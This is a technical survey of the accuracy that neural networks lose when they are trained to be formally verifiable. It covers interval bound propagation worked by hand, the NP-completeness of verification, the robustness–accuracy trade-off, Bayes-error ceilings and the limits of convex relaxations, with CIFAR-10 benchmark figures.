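# How much accuracy neural networks lose when they are trained to be verifiable: image classifiers and sequence models

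## What is proved about a network, and how the accuracy cost is counted

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs that were never tested. For most networks, the proof attempt fails or takes far too long. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained networks so that these proofs succeed, which they call certified training. The resulting networks are far easier to verify, but they tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

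Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a seven-layer image classifier to be verifiable, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 79.21% of the test images correctly. For 65.08% of the test images, a verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) also proved that the label stays correct when every pixel value shifts by up to 2/255 of its full range. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a network of the same design without trying to make it verifiable, and it labelled 91.27% correctly. The difference is about twelve percentage points, and researchers disagree about what causes it and whether it is avoidable.

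### Robustness over a perturbation set

Nobody can prove that an image classifier's labels are right, because nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a dog. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could would probably not need a network. Researchers settle for proving that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged.

Take an image x with the correct label y. The perturbation set B(x) contains every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from its value in x by more than a radius ε. The network turns an image into one score per class and answers with the class that has the highest score. It is robust at x if, for every x′ in B(x) and every wrong class i,

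score of y at x′ − score of i at x′ > 0.

A verifier tries to prove that this difference is above zero for every point in B(x) and every wrong class. The guarantee is local, covering only the surroundings of one image whose label is already known. Such proofs are informative about new images only to the extent that the share of test images with a proof is a fair estimate of the share of new images that would get one.

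Clean accuracy, also called natural, nominal or standard accuracy, is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network answers correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network answers correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness over the perturbation set. Since x itself belongs to B(x), certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack lies between the two. It is the share of images that the network still answers correctly after a program has searched B(x) for a change that makes the answer wrong. The network of Melis and colleagues had an accuracy under attack of 68.39%. Out of every hundred test images, the network got about 21 wrong without any change, the attacks broke another 11, and the verifier proved 65 robust. For the other three, the attacks found no change that made the answer wrong, but the verifier could not prove robustness.

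The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be much wider than that. Mao and colleagues also tested a network of the same design that was trained on attacked images but not trained to be verifiable. It reached 88.67% clean accuracy, 72.41% accuracy under attack and approximately zero certified accuracy. The last figure is based on ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. The network's true share of robust images could be anywhere from almost zero to 72.41%.

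Accuracy under attack can overstate a network's robustness because attacks can miss perturbations that cause errors, which is why the certified figure matters. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after a standard attack had run 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set then found a version of the digit that the network classified as a two.

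### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that a property holds or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the network's true outputs but may be too wide. If every output within the bounds satisfies the property, the property holds; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Incomplete verifiers are fast, and the best current tools use them as a component. Where the bounds are too wide, these tools split the problem into cases and compute new bounds for each one, a method called branch and bound.

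Complete verification takes a lot of computation because of the activation function. Most networks in this field use the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and searching for an input that violates the property becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an early complete verifier and proved several properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 300 ReLUs each. These networks were ten times larger than any that earlier methods had handled, and the verifier could handle them because it didn't have to consider the on and off cases separately for many of the ReLUs.

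Katz and colleagues also stated that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as everything else in NP. No known method solves such problems quickly in all cases. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found gaps in the proof. Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate, but that input consists of real numbers, and they put no limit on how many digits those numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU and leaves a linear program to check. It follows that a verifier needs only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs.

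To show that the problem is also as hard as the rest of NP, they turned a known hard problem into a network. In 3SAT one has a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables or their negations, and must decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Small groups of neurons can imitate "not" and "or", and a last neuron can add up the satisfied clauses. Asking whether the output can reach the number of clauses then amounts to solving the 3SAT problem. One difficulty remains, which is that network inputs are real numbers and truth values are not. Sälzer and Lange handled it with the expression

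ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals zero only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1, so that a condition on this output forces the input to be a truth value. (The corresponding part of the 2017 construction also gave zero for some inputs in between.)

Finding a violation is still hard in the worst case when the network is shallow or narrow. Sälzer and Lange showed that a single layer and a single output are enough for hardness. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reduction from 3SAT for narrow networks that packs all the truth values into the base-4 digits of one input number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks under several definitions of robustness. A violation has a short certificate, but no short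 certificate is known for the absence of one, so a verifier may have to go through the cases.

These results concern the worst case, so a verifier may still settle particular networks quickly. They also mean that certified accuracy depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a weaker method when time ran out, and counted an image as a failure if neither method verified it. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, allowed 1,000 seconds per image and needed 1,311 hours for the networks from a single training method on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 100 seconds, they needed 208 hours and found the same best networks.

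### Two bounds on the worst-case loss

Normal training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. Training for robustness replaces the loss at x by the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation set:

minimise over the weights: the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the maximum over x′ in B(x) of L(x′, y).

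Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would have to do it for every image at every step, so all practical methods approximate it.

Adversarial training approximates the maximum loss over B(x) from below. An attack called projected gradient descent starts at a point in B(x), moves repeatedly in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the set whenever it leaves. Training then uses the loss at the final point. Because that point lies in B(x), its loss cannot exceed the maximum, but it can be much lower, as in the case of the handwritten eight.

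Certified training approximates the maximum from above. An incomplete verifier computes the lowest score that the correct class could have over B(x) and the highest score that each wrong class could have, and the training program evaluates the loss on this combination of scores. No input in B(x) can do worse. Quite possibly no input in B(x) does as badly either, since the unfavourable scores may belong to different inputs, or to none. Together:

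loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss at the computed limits.

A low enough value on the right proves robustness at that training image, while a low value on the left gives no assurance about the middle. The right-hand side is the sum of the real worst case and the verifier's looseness, which is the gap between the range it computes and the range the network can reach. Training lowers this sum, so a change of weights that only reduces looseness counts as progress, even if it does not make the network more robust and makes it fit the data less well.

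Practitioners soften this by mixing losses. Gowal and colleagues began training on the ordinary clean loss alone, then added the upper bound, ending with equal weights on the two. Later methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP combine attacks with computed bounds. The resulting loss is not a guaranteed upper bound, so the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier that runs after training.

### Interval bound propagation, worked by hand

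The cheapest way to get an upper bound is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It assigns each neuron a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits through the network layer by layer. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, with weights W and biases b, and write the incoming limits as a centre x and a half-width r. Then

new centre = Wx + b,
new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The new limits are the centre minus and plus the half-width. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to both limits gives correct limits for its output. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network.

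Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs,

out = ReLU(x + 1) − w·ReLU(x),

where x can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 and the property to prove is out > 0.25. Set w = 1. For negative x the second ReLU is off and the output is x + 1, which climbs from 0.5 to 1. For positive x the two terms cancel, since (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range is 0.5 to 1, and the property holds comfortably.

IBP starts with centre 0 and half-width 0.5. In the first layer, x + 1 has centre 1, x has centre 0, and both have half-width 0.5. The ReLUs turn these into the ranges 0.5 to 1.5 and 0 to 0.5, whose centres are 1 and 0.25 and whose half-widths are 0.5 and 0.25. In the output layer, IBP subtracts the centres and adds the half-widths, and both results are 0.75. The computed range is therefore 0 to 1.5, and the proof fails.

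| | w = 1 | w = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True range of the output | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Centre and half-width from IBP | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
| Range from IBP | 0 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 1.5 |
| Does IBP prove out > 0.25? | no | yes |
| Output at x = 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |

The lower limit of 0 is impossible to reach because it combines the smallest value of ReLU(x + 1), which occurs at x = −0.5, with the largest value of ReLU(x), which occurs at x = 0.5. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes how interval arithmetic in general ignores the dependencies between nodes, and how each layer enlarges the overestimate from the layer before.

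A complete verifier would avoid this by splitting the input range at x = 0. IBP then gives 0.5 to 1 on the negative half and 0.5 to 1.5 on the positive half, and both ranges are above 0.25. The one undecided ReLU in this example creates two cases, but a real network may have thousands of undecided ReLUs.

Certified training changes the network instead. With w = 0.4, the computed range is 0.3 to 1.5 and the proof succeeds without splitting, but the output no longer levels off at 1 and keeps rising to 1.3. If the data called for the level stretch, the network is now wrong there. For w between 0 and 1, the slope of the function to the right of zero is 1 − w, and the computed range is wider than the true range by exactly w, so the cancellation that levels the curve also makes the computed range looser. IBP can prove the property only for w below 0.5, which leaves an error of more than 0.25 at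 x = 0.5. Yet the property is true for every w from 0 up to 2.5. The network with w = 1 already satisfied the property, and it lost accuracy only so that a weak verifier could prove this.

The result in this example depends on holding the inner weights fixed. The network 1 − ReLU(−x) has the same outputs as the w = 1 network for every x from −0.5 to 0.5, and IBP computes its range exactly, as 0.5 to 1. Written this way, the function can be verified with no loss of accuracy. Gowal and colleagues observed a similar effect in large networks. IBP limits are very loose for an arbitrary network, but they become much tighter as IBP training changes the weights. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues proved that, for networks without activation functions, the limits get looser with width and depth at the start of training and IBP training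 tightens them. Their experiments found the same pattern in ReLU networks.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) measures how much the computed output range can be tightened without losing accuracy. It uses a different way of computing the range and adds a penalty on the range's width to the training loss. On both benchmarks, the computed range matched the outputs found by sampling once the penalty weight reached 0.05. With no looseness left to remove, a heavier penalty could narrow the range only by flattening the function, and accuracy fell.

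### Three baselines for the accuracy cost

The accuracy cost of a verifiable network is the clean accuracy of a baseline minus the clean accuracy of the network, in percentage points. Papers use different baselines, often without comment, and the choice changes the measured cost considerably.

The CIFAR-10 network from the beginning of this section has an accuracy of 79.21%, which is 12.06 points below the 91.27% that the same architecture reaches with normal training. Its error rate more than doubles, from 8.73% to 20.79%. This comparison keeps the network's size and shape fixed and attributes the whole difference to the combined effect of making the network robust and making that robustness provable.

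The loss is 9.46 points relative to the same architecture with adversarial training, which reached 88.67%. The remaining 2.60 points come from training the network to resist attacks, and would be lost even without proofs. Comparing with an adversarially trained network is the right way to measure the extra loss from a guarantee, but the result depends on which version of adversarial training is used. At the larger radius of 8/255, the network of Melis and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 53.69%, which they report as a loss of 19.86 points relative to an adversarially trained network with 73.55%. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues adversarially trained a network of the same design that reached 78.71%, and relative to that network the loss would be 25.02 points.

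The remaining baseline is the best model available for the task, whatever its architecture. Papers on certified training rarely use it. CTBENCH compares its certified networks with a normally trained network of the same seven-layer design, CNN7, which Kaulen and colleagues call the field's de facto standard architecture. Researchers stay with a network of this size largely because the running time of the best verifiers grows exponentially with network size. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, CNN7 reaches only 47.96% accuracy with normal training, so much of the accuracy is already missing before certified training begins.

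If A is the clean accuracy of the best available model on CIFAR-10, the verifiable network's clean accuracy is (A − 91.27) + 12.06 points lower. The usual comparison reports only the second term. Whether the first term should also count depends on why the network is small. If a user would have run a large model but gave it up because no verifier could handle it, the whole sum is accuracy lost to verifiability. The aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues may be different because they had to run on board, and a designer who needs a compact network anyway loses no further accuracy by choosing one that a verifier can handle.

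A figure for lost accuracy should also be reported with the certified accuracy, because a normally trained network loses no accuracy, but nothing is proved about it. Every training method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues compare their CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255 with one trained by another method, CC-DIST, which has 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy. The CC-DIST network is 2.34 points higher on clean accuracy and 0.48 points lower on certified accuracy, so neither network is better on both. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue for comparing whole Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. When they searched the settings of older and newer methods systematically, they found networks that beat most published results on both measures, so some of the accuracy loss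 reported in the literature came from poor tuning.

Kaulen and colleagues also found a bias that may make accuracy costs based on published results too low. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test set itself. When Kaulen and colleagues instead used a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, set aside for this, every front they obtained was strictly worse. Published clean and certified accuracies are therefore somewhat too high as estimates for new images.

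## The view that the loss cannot be avoided

On some tasks, every robust classifier makes extra mistakes on unchanged inputs, whether or not anyone tries to prove it robust, and neither better training nor a better verifier can recover that accuracy. On other tasks, an accurate and robust classifier exists, but the method of proof may fail on every network that computes it. Researchers have proved theorems in support of both claims. A better verifier could recover the accuracy lost to the method of proof.

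### A task where robustness costs accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task and proved that it has a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives d + 1 numbers, called features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. One of these features alone is almost useless for predicting y, but their average has mean ηy and a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η is at least 3/√d, the sign of the average matches y more than 99% of the time.

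With 10,000 weak features, η can be as small as 0.03. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 has little effect on the first feature, which is 1 or −1, but can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Their average then has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time.

Relying less on the weak features would help, but it lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

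δp / (1 − p)

against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η. For p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 is the ratio of inputs whose first feature is correct to inputs whose first feature is misleading. After the attack, inputs with label +1 and a correct first feature look exactly like unchanged inputs with label −1 and a misleading one. A classifier has to give both groups the same answers, so an answer that is right for the attacked group is wrong for the unchanged group. Each percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

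More training data cannot help, since the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the data distribution. Clean and robust accuracy depend instead on the training objective. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a standard linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy on this task. The same classifier trained on the worst-case loss reaches p on both.

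That result also limits the size of the loss. Using only the first feature gives 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy when p = 0.95, so robustness never has to reduce accuracy by more than about five points. In general the loss is about 1 − p, where p is a number chosen for the construction. The construction proves that a trade-off can exist, but it doesn't show how large the trade-off is for photographs. It also applies to robustness whether or not that robustness is proved, so the closest comparison in the CIFAR-10 results is the 2.60-point difference between normal and adversarial training. That difference is less than a quarter of the 12.06 points that the verifiable network loses.

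Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in real images. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Normal training gave weight even to pixels that correlated only weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels no weight. Normal training also produced a robust classifier when they removed the weakly correlated pixels first. As they put more of them back, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. With deep networks, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full training sets.

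Tsipras and colleagues say that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. They are answering the objection that an accurate and robust classifier must exist because people recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes to pixels.

### Whether real classes are close enough together

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes the construction, arguing that its attacked inputs are not proper adversarial examples. The objection uses a simplified version with one normally distributed feature, p = 0.9 and η = 3. Suppose an input has label +1 and features −1 and 3, and the attack changes the features to −1 and −3. Both features now indicate the label −1, and nearly every unattacked input with those values has that label. −1 is therefore the best possible guess, and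 it counts as wrong only because the definition of robustness keeps the original label. In the full construction, the attack also moves a typical input to a place where the other label is far more likely. The trade-off therefore depends on a perturbation set large enough to reach from one class into the other.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) tested whether this happens in standard image sets, and found that images of different classes lie further apart than the usual radii. If any two images with different labels differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel value, a classifier can give every input the label of the nearest image in the set. An input x′ within ε of an image x is more than ε away from every image of another class, so it gets the label of x. This classifier is right on every image in the set and robust at radius ε. The paper concludes that the trade-off in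 image classification comes from the networks and the methods for training them, and is not intrinsic.

The measurement covers only the images in the data sets, and the paper acknowledges that it does not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution they come from. This matters because data from the Tsipras construction would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs with opposite labels typically differ by about 6 in the feature where they differ most, which is a hundred times the radius of 0.06. Any sample of ordinary size would look well separated, and a classifier that had memorised it would be accurate and robust on it, but the trade-off would remain on new inputs. Separation in a test set proves that some function can classify that set robustly without losing accuracy, but that function may be impossible to find without the test labels.

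### A ceiling from overlapping classes

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) tried to estimate how much the classes overlap in the data distribution. The Bayes error of a task is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach, even with full knowledge of the data. It is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class, as with a blurred photograph that could show either a cat or a dog.

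Zhang and Sun model the demand for robustness by spreading the probability of each class evenly over the perturbation set around every input, an operation called convolution. They prove that this never reduces the Bayes error. To calculate an upper bound on certified accuracy, they count every input too close to the boundary between the spread-out classes as an error. For the remaining inputs, they add the probability that the label is not the most likely one. The upper bound is 100% minus this total.

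They tried this on Chan, an artificial data set with two input features and two classes. At a radius of 0.15, spreading raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%. Near the centre of the data, it changed the more common class from 0 to 1. The best classifier for the spread-out data therefore predicts class 1 there, which is wrong for most of the unchanged inputs in that region, so requiring robustness directly lowers clean accuracy.

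On Moons, another artificial dataset with two features, the ceiling at radius 0.15 is 85.72%. A small network reached 84.24% certified accuracy after certified training, so better training could add at most 1.48 percentage points. Its clean accuracy was 89.66%, compared with 91.23% after normal training. This ceiling is more reliable than those for photographs because Zhang and Sun know the exact distribution of Moons.

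For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, they report a ceiling of 67.49% and a best certified accuracy of 62.84% as of 2023. The 2026 network of Melis and colleagues has 65.08%, the highest figure at this radius among the results described so far. This closes about half of the gap between the 2023 result and the ceiling.

Zhang and Sun regard the slow progress of certified training as consistent with such a limit. But progress could be slow for other reasons, including the poor tuning that Kaulen and colleagues found in many published results. They also describe the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as mostly unexplored for certified training with deterministic guarantees.

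The CIFAR-10 ceiling depends heavily on how Zhang and Sun estimated the distribution of images. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around every known image and adds up the bumps. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the known images are very sparse in a space of that size. The estimate therefore has to fill large gaps, and wider bumps produce more overlap between classes. If labels were certain and the classes lay more than 4ε apart, the calculation would find no overlap and the ceiling would be 100%. An adversarially trained network in CTBENCH had 72.41% accuracy under attack at this radius, which is consistent with the ceiling only if the attacks missed about five percentage points of errors.

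Zhang and Sun argue against the evidence of class separation, saying that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty about labels always remains. They cite CIFAR-10H, a project in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, leaving more than a third without a single fixed label. But doubtful labels should lower clean accuracy too, and Zhang and Sun put the ordinary Bayes error of their two image sets at only 3.1% to 5.2%. Most of the loss below the ceiling comes from the spreading step, whose effect depends entirely on how near the classes are to each other.

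A weaker robustness guarantee lowers the unavoidable error. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies classifiers whose predictions need to stay the same only with high probability over the perturbation set. The lower limit on their error equals the Bayes error for full robustness within a much smaller perturbation radius.

All of these ceilings apply to certified or robust accuracy, and clean accuracy can be higher.

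### What interval bounds cannot prove

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, IBP may be too weak to prove that it is robust. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved such a limit for a data set of three points. The points −2, 0 and 2 have the labels −1, +1 and −1, and the sign of the network's output is its predicted label. The midpoints between neighbours are −1 and 1, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. No ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP prove robustness at every such radius.

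A classifier that is robust at all these radii has a positive output between −1 and 1 and a negative output just outside. Its output changes continuously, so it must be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, IBP computes a range containing that output for some interval strictly between them. The computed range for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore contains 0, so IBP cannot prove that the output is positive on that interval.

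For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x| and is robust at the point 0 for every radius below 1. When x lies between −a and a, IBP's bounds allow both ReLUs to equal a at once, although at most one of them can be above zero for any x. The computed lower bound is therefore 1 − 2a instead of 1 − a, and IBP can prove robustness at 0 only for radii below 0.5.

A different network does much better. Define

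s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9)),
out = 1 − 2s(x) − 2s(−x).

The step function s is 0 up to x = 0.9, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1.1 and stays there. Within 0.9 of each of the three points, both steps are flat, and IBP computes their values exactly. The output is 1 around the point 0 and −1 around the other two, so IBP proves robustness at radius 0.9 with four ReLUs. Steeper steps bring the provable radius arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem shows only that no single network works for all radii up to the midpoint.

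Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy was then about 60% and the best clean accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem explains this gap poorly because benchmarks use a fixed radius. If the classes are well over twice that radius apart, a proof does not need to reach the midpoint between them.

Their theorem for networks with one hidden layer also applies to small radii. The points lie two apart on a line, with alternating labels. For any radius α up to 1, no such network can classify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points in a way that IBP can prove robust. At radius 0.1, this means 25 or more points. The function must change direction each time the label switches, and a neuron that produces this change stays active all the way to one end of the line. The contributions of these neurons largely cancel in the true output,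 but IBP adds the widths of their intervals, so its bounds become too loose at one end of the line. A network with one hidden layer can be robust on these points, but IBP can't prove it. A second hidden layer solves this problem because it can flatten each step, as in the example with four ReLUs. The seven-layer networks common in this field are deep enough to do this.

### Tighter bounds than intervals

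IBP is the loosest of the common methods for computing bounds, so the limits might disappear with tighter ones. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines methods that replace each ReLU with a simple region containing its graph, and studies which functions can be represented by a ReLU network whose output range these methods compute exactly for every box of inputs. The tightest such region for a single ReLU is a triangle, bounded below by the ReLU itself and above by the straight line between its end points. DeepPoly, which takes less computation, uses one line below and one above.

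For functions of one variable, the triangle can give exact bounds for all convex piecewise linear functions, including some for which IBP cannot. With two variables, it cannot do this even for max(x, y), the larger of two numbers. The obvious network is y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the upper edge of the triangle is ½(x − y + 1). Adding y gives ½(x + y + 1), which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. A larger network does not remove the error. Close enough to some point on the line x = y, each of its ReLUs either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Baader and colleagues show that the whole network can then be replaced by one with a single ReLU without loosening the bounds, and that network has the error just calculated.

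This is surprising because the exact range is easy to find by other means. The function max(x, y) never falls when an input rises, so its values at two corners of the box are the ends of the range. The error is also small on small boxes. It is h/2 for the obvious network on a box of width h, though such errors can accumulate over many neurons.

Multi-neuron relaxations describe several ReLUs together and so retain some of the dependencies between them. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that these are not exact for all networks either, even when they describe each entire layer as tightly as a convex region can. In their example, the first ReLU layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1). A convex region that contains the first two points also contains the line between them, so the relaxation must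 include (1, 1). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the first layer's outputs u₁ and u₂. The true minimum of this sum is 1, but its value at (1, 1) is 0. For other networks, the error can be arbitrarily large. The problem remains when the relaxation describes any fixed number of layers together, and when sigmoid or tanh replaces ReLU.

However, the same paper shows that any ReLU network can be given a polynomial number of extra neurons, without changing its outputs, so that a multi-neuron relaxation computes its range exactly. No method that treats neurons separately allows this in general. Splitting the input region into suitable pieces also makes the multi-neuron relaxation exact. The table lists the functions that some ReLU network can represent with exact bounds.

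| Method of proof | Functions of one variable | Functions of several variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | all monotone ones, but not all convex ones | not even max(x, y) |
| DeepPoly | all monotone and all convex ones | not even max(x, y) |
| Triangle | all monotone and all convex ones | not even max(x, y) |
| Multi-neuron | all | all |

All entries refer to continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. The last column lists failures of methods that handle one neuron at a time. Multi-neuron methods avoid these failures but need far more computation.

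### Why existence is not enough

A robustness proof does not need exact bounds if the correct class wins by a clear margin, because bounds with a small error are then enough. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that for every continuous function on a bounded, closed region and every positive tolerance, there is a ReLU network that stays within the tolerance of the function. IBP also computes this network's output range on every box to within the same tolerance. The result holds for tighter methods too. It is consistent with the limits for max(x, y), where the error can be made tiny but never zero. It is also consistent with the three-point theorem, where the margin shrinks to zero at the midpoint, so any fixed tolerance is eventually too large.

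So if the task allows an accurate classifier that is robust by a clear margin, IBP alone does not force any loss of accuracy. Yet certified training still produces networks that lose accuracy, and the existence theorem does little to show how training could avoid this, since it puts no practical limit on the size of the network. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extended the theorem to other activation functions and also showed that no efficient general way to construct such networks exists, whichever method is used to compute bounds.

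Networks with tight bounds can also be rare among those that compute the same function. For example, a convex function of one variable made of 11 straight pieces, one of them flat, has ten bends. A network with one hidden layer can use one ReLU for each bend, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives 1,024 versions of the same function. The results of Baader and colleagues in 2023 imply that the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for all of them. The version of DeepPoly that always uses zero as its lower line gives exact bounds for only one. All 1,024 have the same clean loss, so minimizing that loss in ordinary training does not favor that one.

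The existence theorem also starts from a known function, whereas training has only a limited number of labelled examples to work from. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty of robust classification to learning classifiers that stay robust on new inputs, and emphasises the amount of training data. Most of its classifiers are built so that their outputs can never change by more than their inputs do. This guarantees a degree of robustness without IBP, so loose interval bounds cannot explain the difficulty in those classifiers.

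## The view that the loss comes from the training method

Existence theorems allow for accurate networks that IBP can prove robust, but certified training does not find them. Several groups that develop these methods attribute much of this failure to over-regularisation. Regularisation is any pressure during training that keeps a network simple, such as a penalty on large weights. A loose bound regularises the network because training on it penalises outputs that the network can never produce.

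Suppose a two-class network is robust at an image x. In the worst case within the perturbation set, the score of the correct class exceeds the other score by 2, so the loss there is ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.13. If IBP computes a lower bound of −5 for this difference, the IBP loss is ln(1 + e⁵) = 5.01. Halving the weights and biases of the last layer halves every score and every bound. The lower bound rises to −2.5 and the IBP loss falls to 2.58, although the network still gives the same answers and its true worst-case loss has risen to 0.31. Training therefore shrinks the weights of a network that was already robust. Scaling them all down by the same factor never produces a proof, because the lower bound stays below zero. A proof requires training to change the network in a way that tightens the bounds.

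### Propagation tightness

In their 2023 analysis of IBP training, Mao and colleagues measure how tight the bounds are with a ratio τ, which they call propagation tightness. It is the width of the narrowest interval that contains an output, divided by the width of the interval that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its bounds are almost useless. For a network with two layers of weights W₁ and W₂, no activation functions and input half-widths r,

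narrowest half-width = |W₂W₁|r,
IBP half-width = |W₂||W₁|r.

The exact calculation multiplies the weights first, so terms with opposite signs can cancel. IBP removes the minus signs first, and then nothing cancels.

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons that compute x and 0.8x, and its output subtracts the second from the first. The output is 0.2x, so its true half-width is 0.2ε. IBP computes 1.8ε, so τ is 1/9, and IBP at radius ε gives the limits that an exact calculation would give at radius 9ε. Training this network with IBP at a radius of 2/255 would therefore require the margin needed for robustness at 18/255.

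For τ to equal 1 in a two-layer network of this kind, all the paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. If no weight is zero, two pixels that both raise the score for "cat" must also either both raise or both lower the score for "dog". With ten inputs and ten outputs, the network has 100 such effects, and training can set the signs of only 19 of them freely. Additional layers make the condition stricter, but robustness does not require it.

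A network's τ is far below 1 when training starts. Mao and colleagues calculate an expected tightness of about 0.056 for two layers with 500 hidden neurons and random weights, and the value falls exponentially with depth. For ReLU networks they use a local version of τ, which counts only the neurons active for a given image. The table shows their measurements for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT attacks intermediate layers and uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a light penalty. Mao and colleagues took both methods' accuracies from earlier papers.

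| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy | Tightness τ | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
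| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

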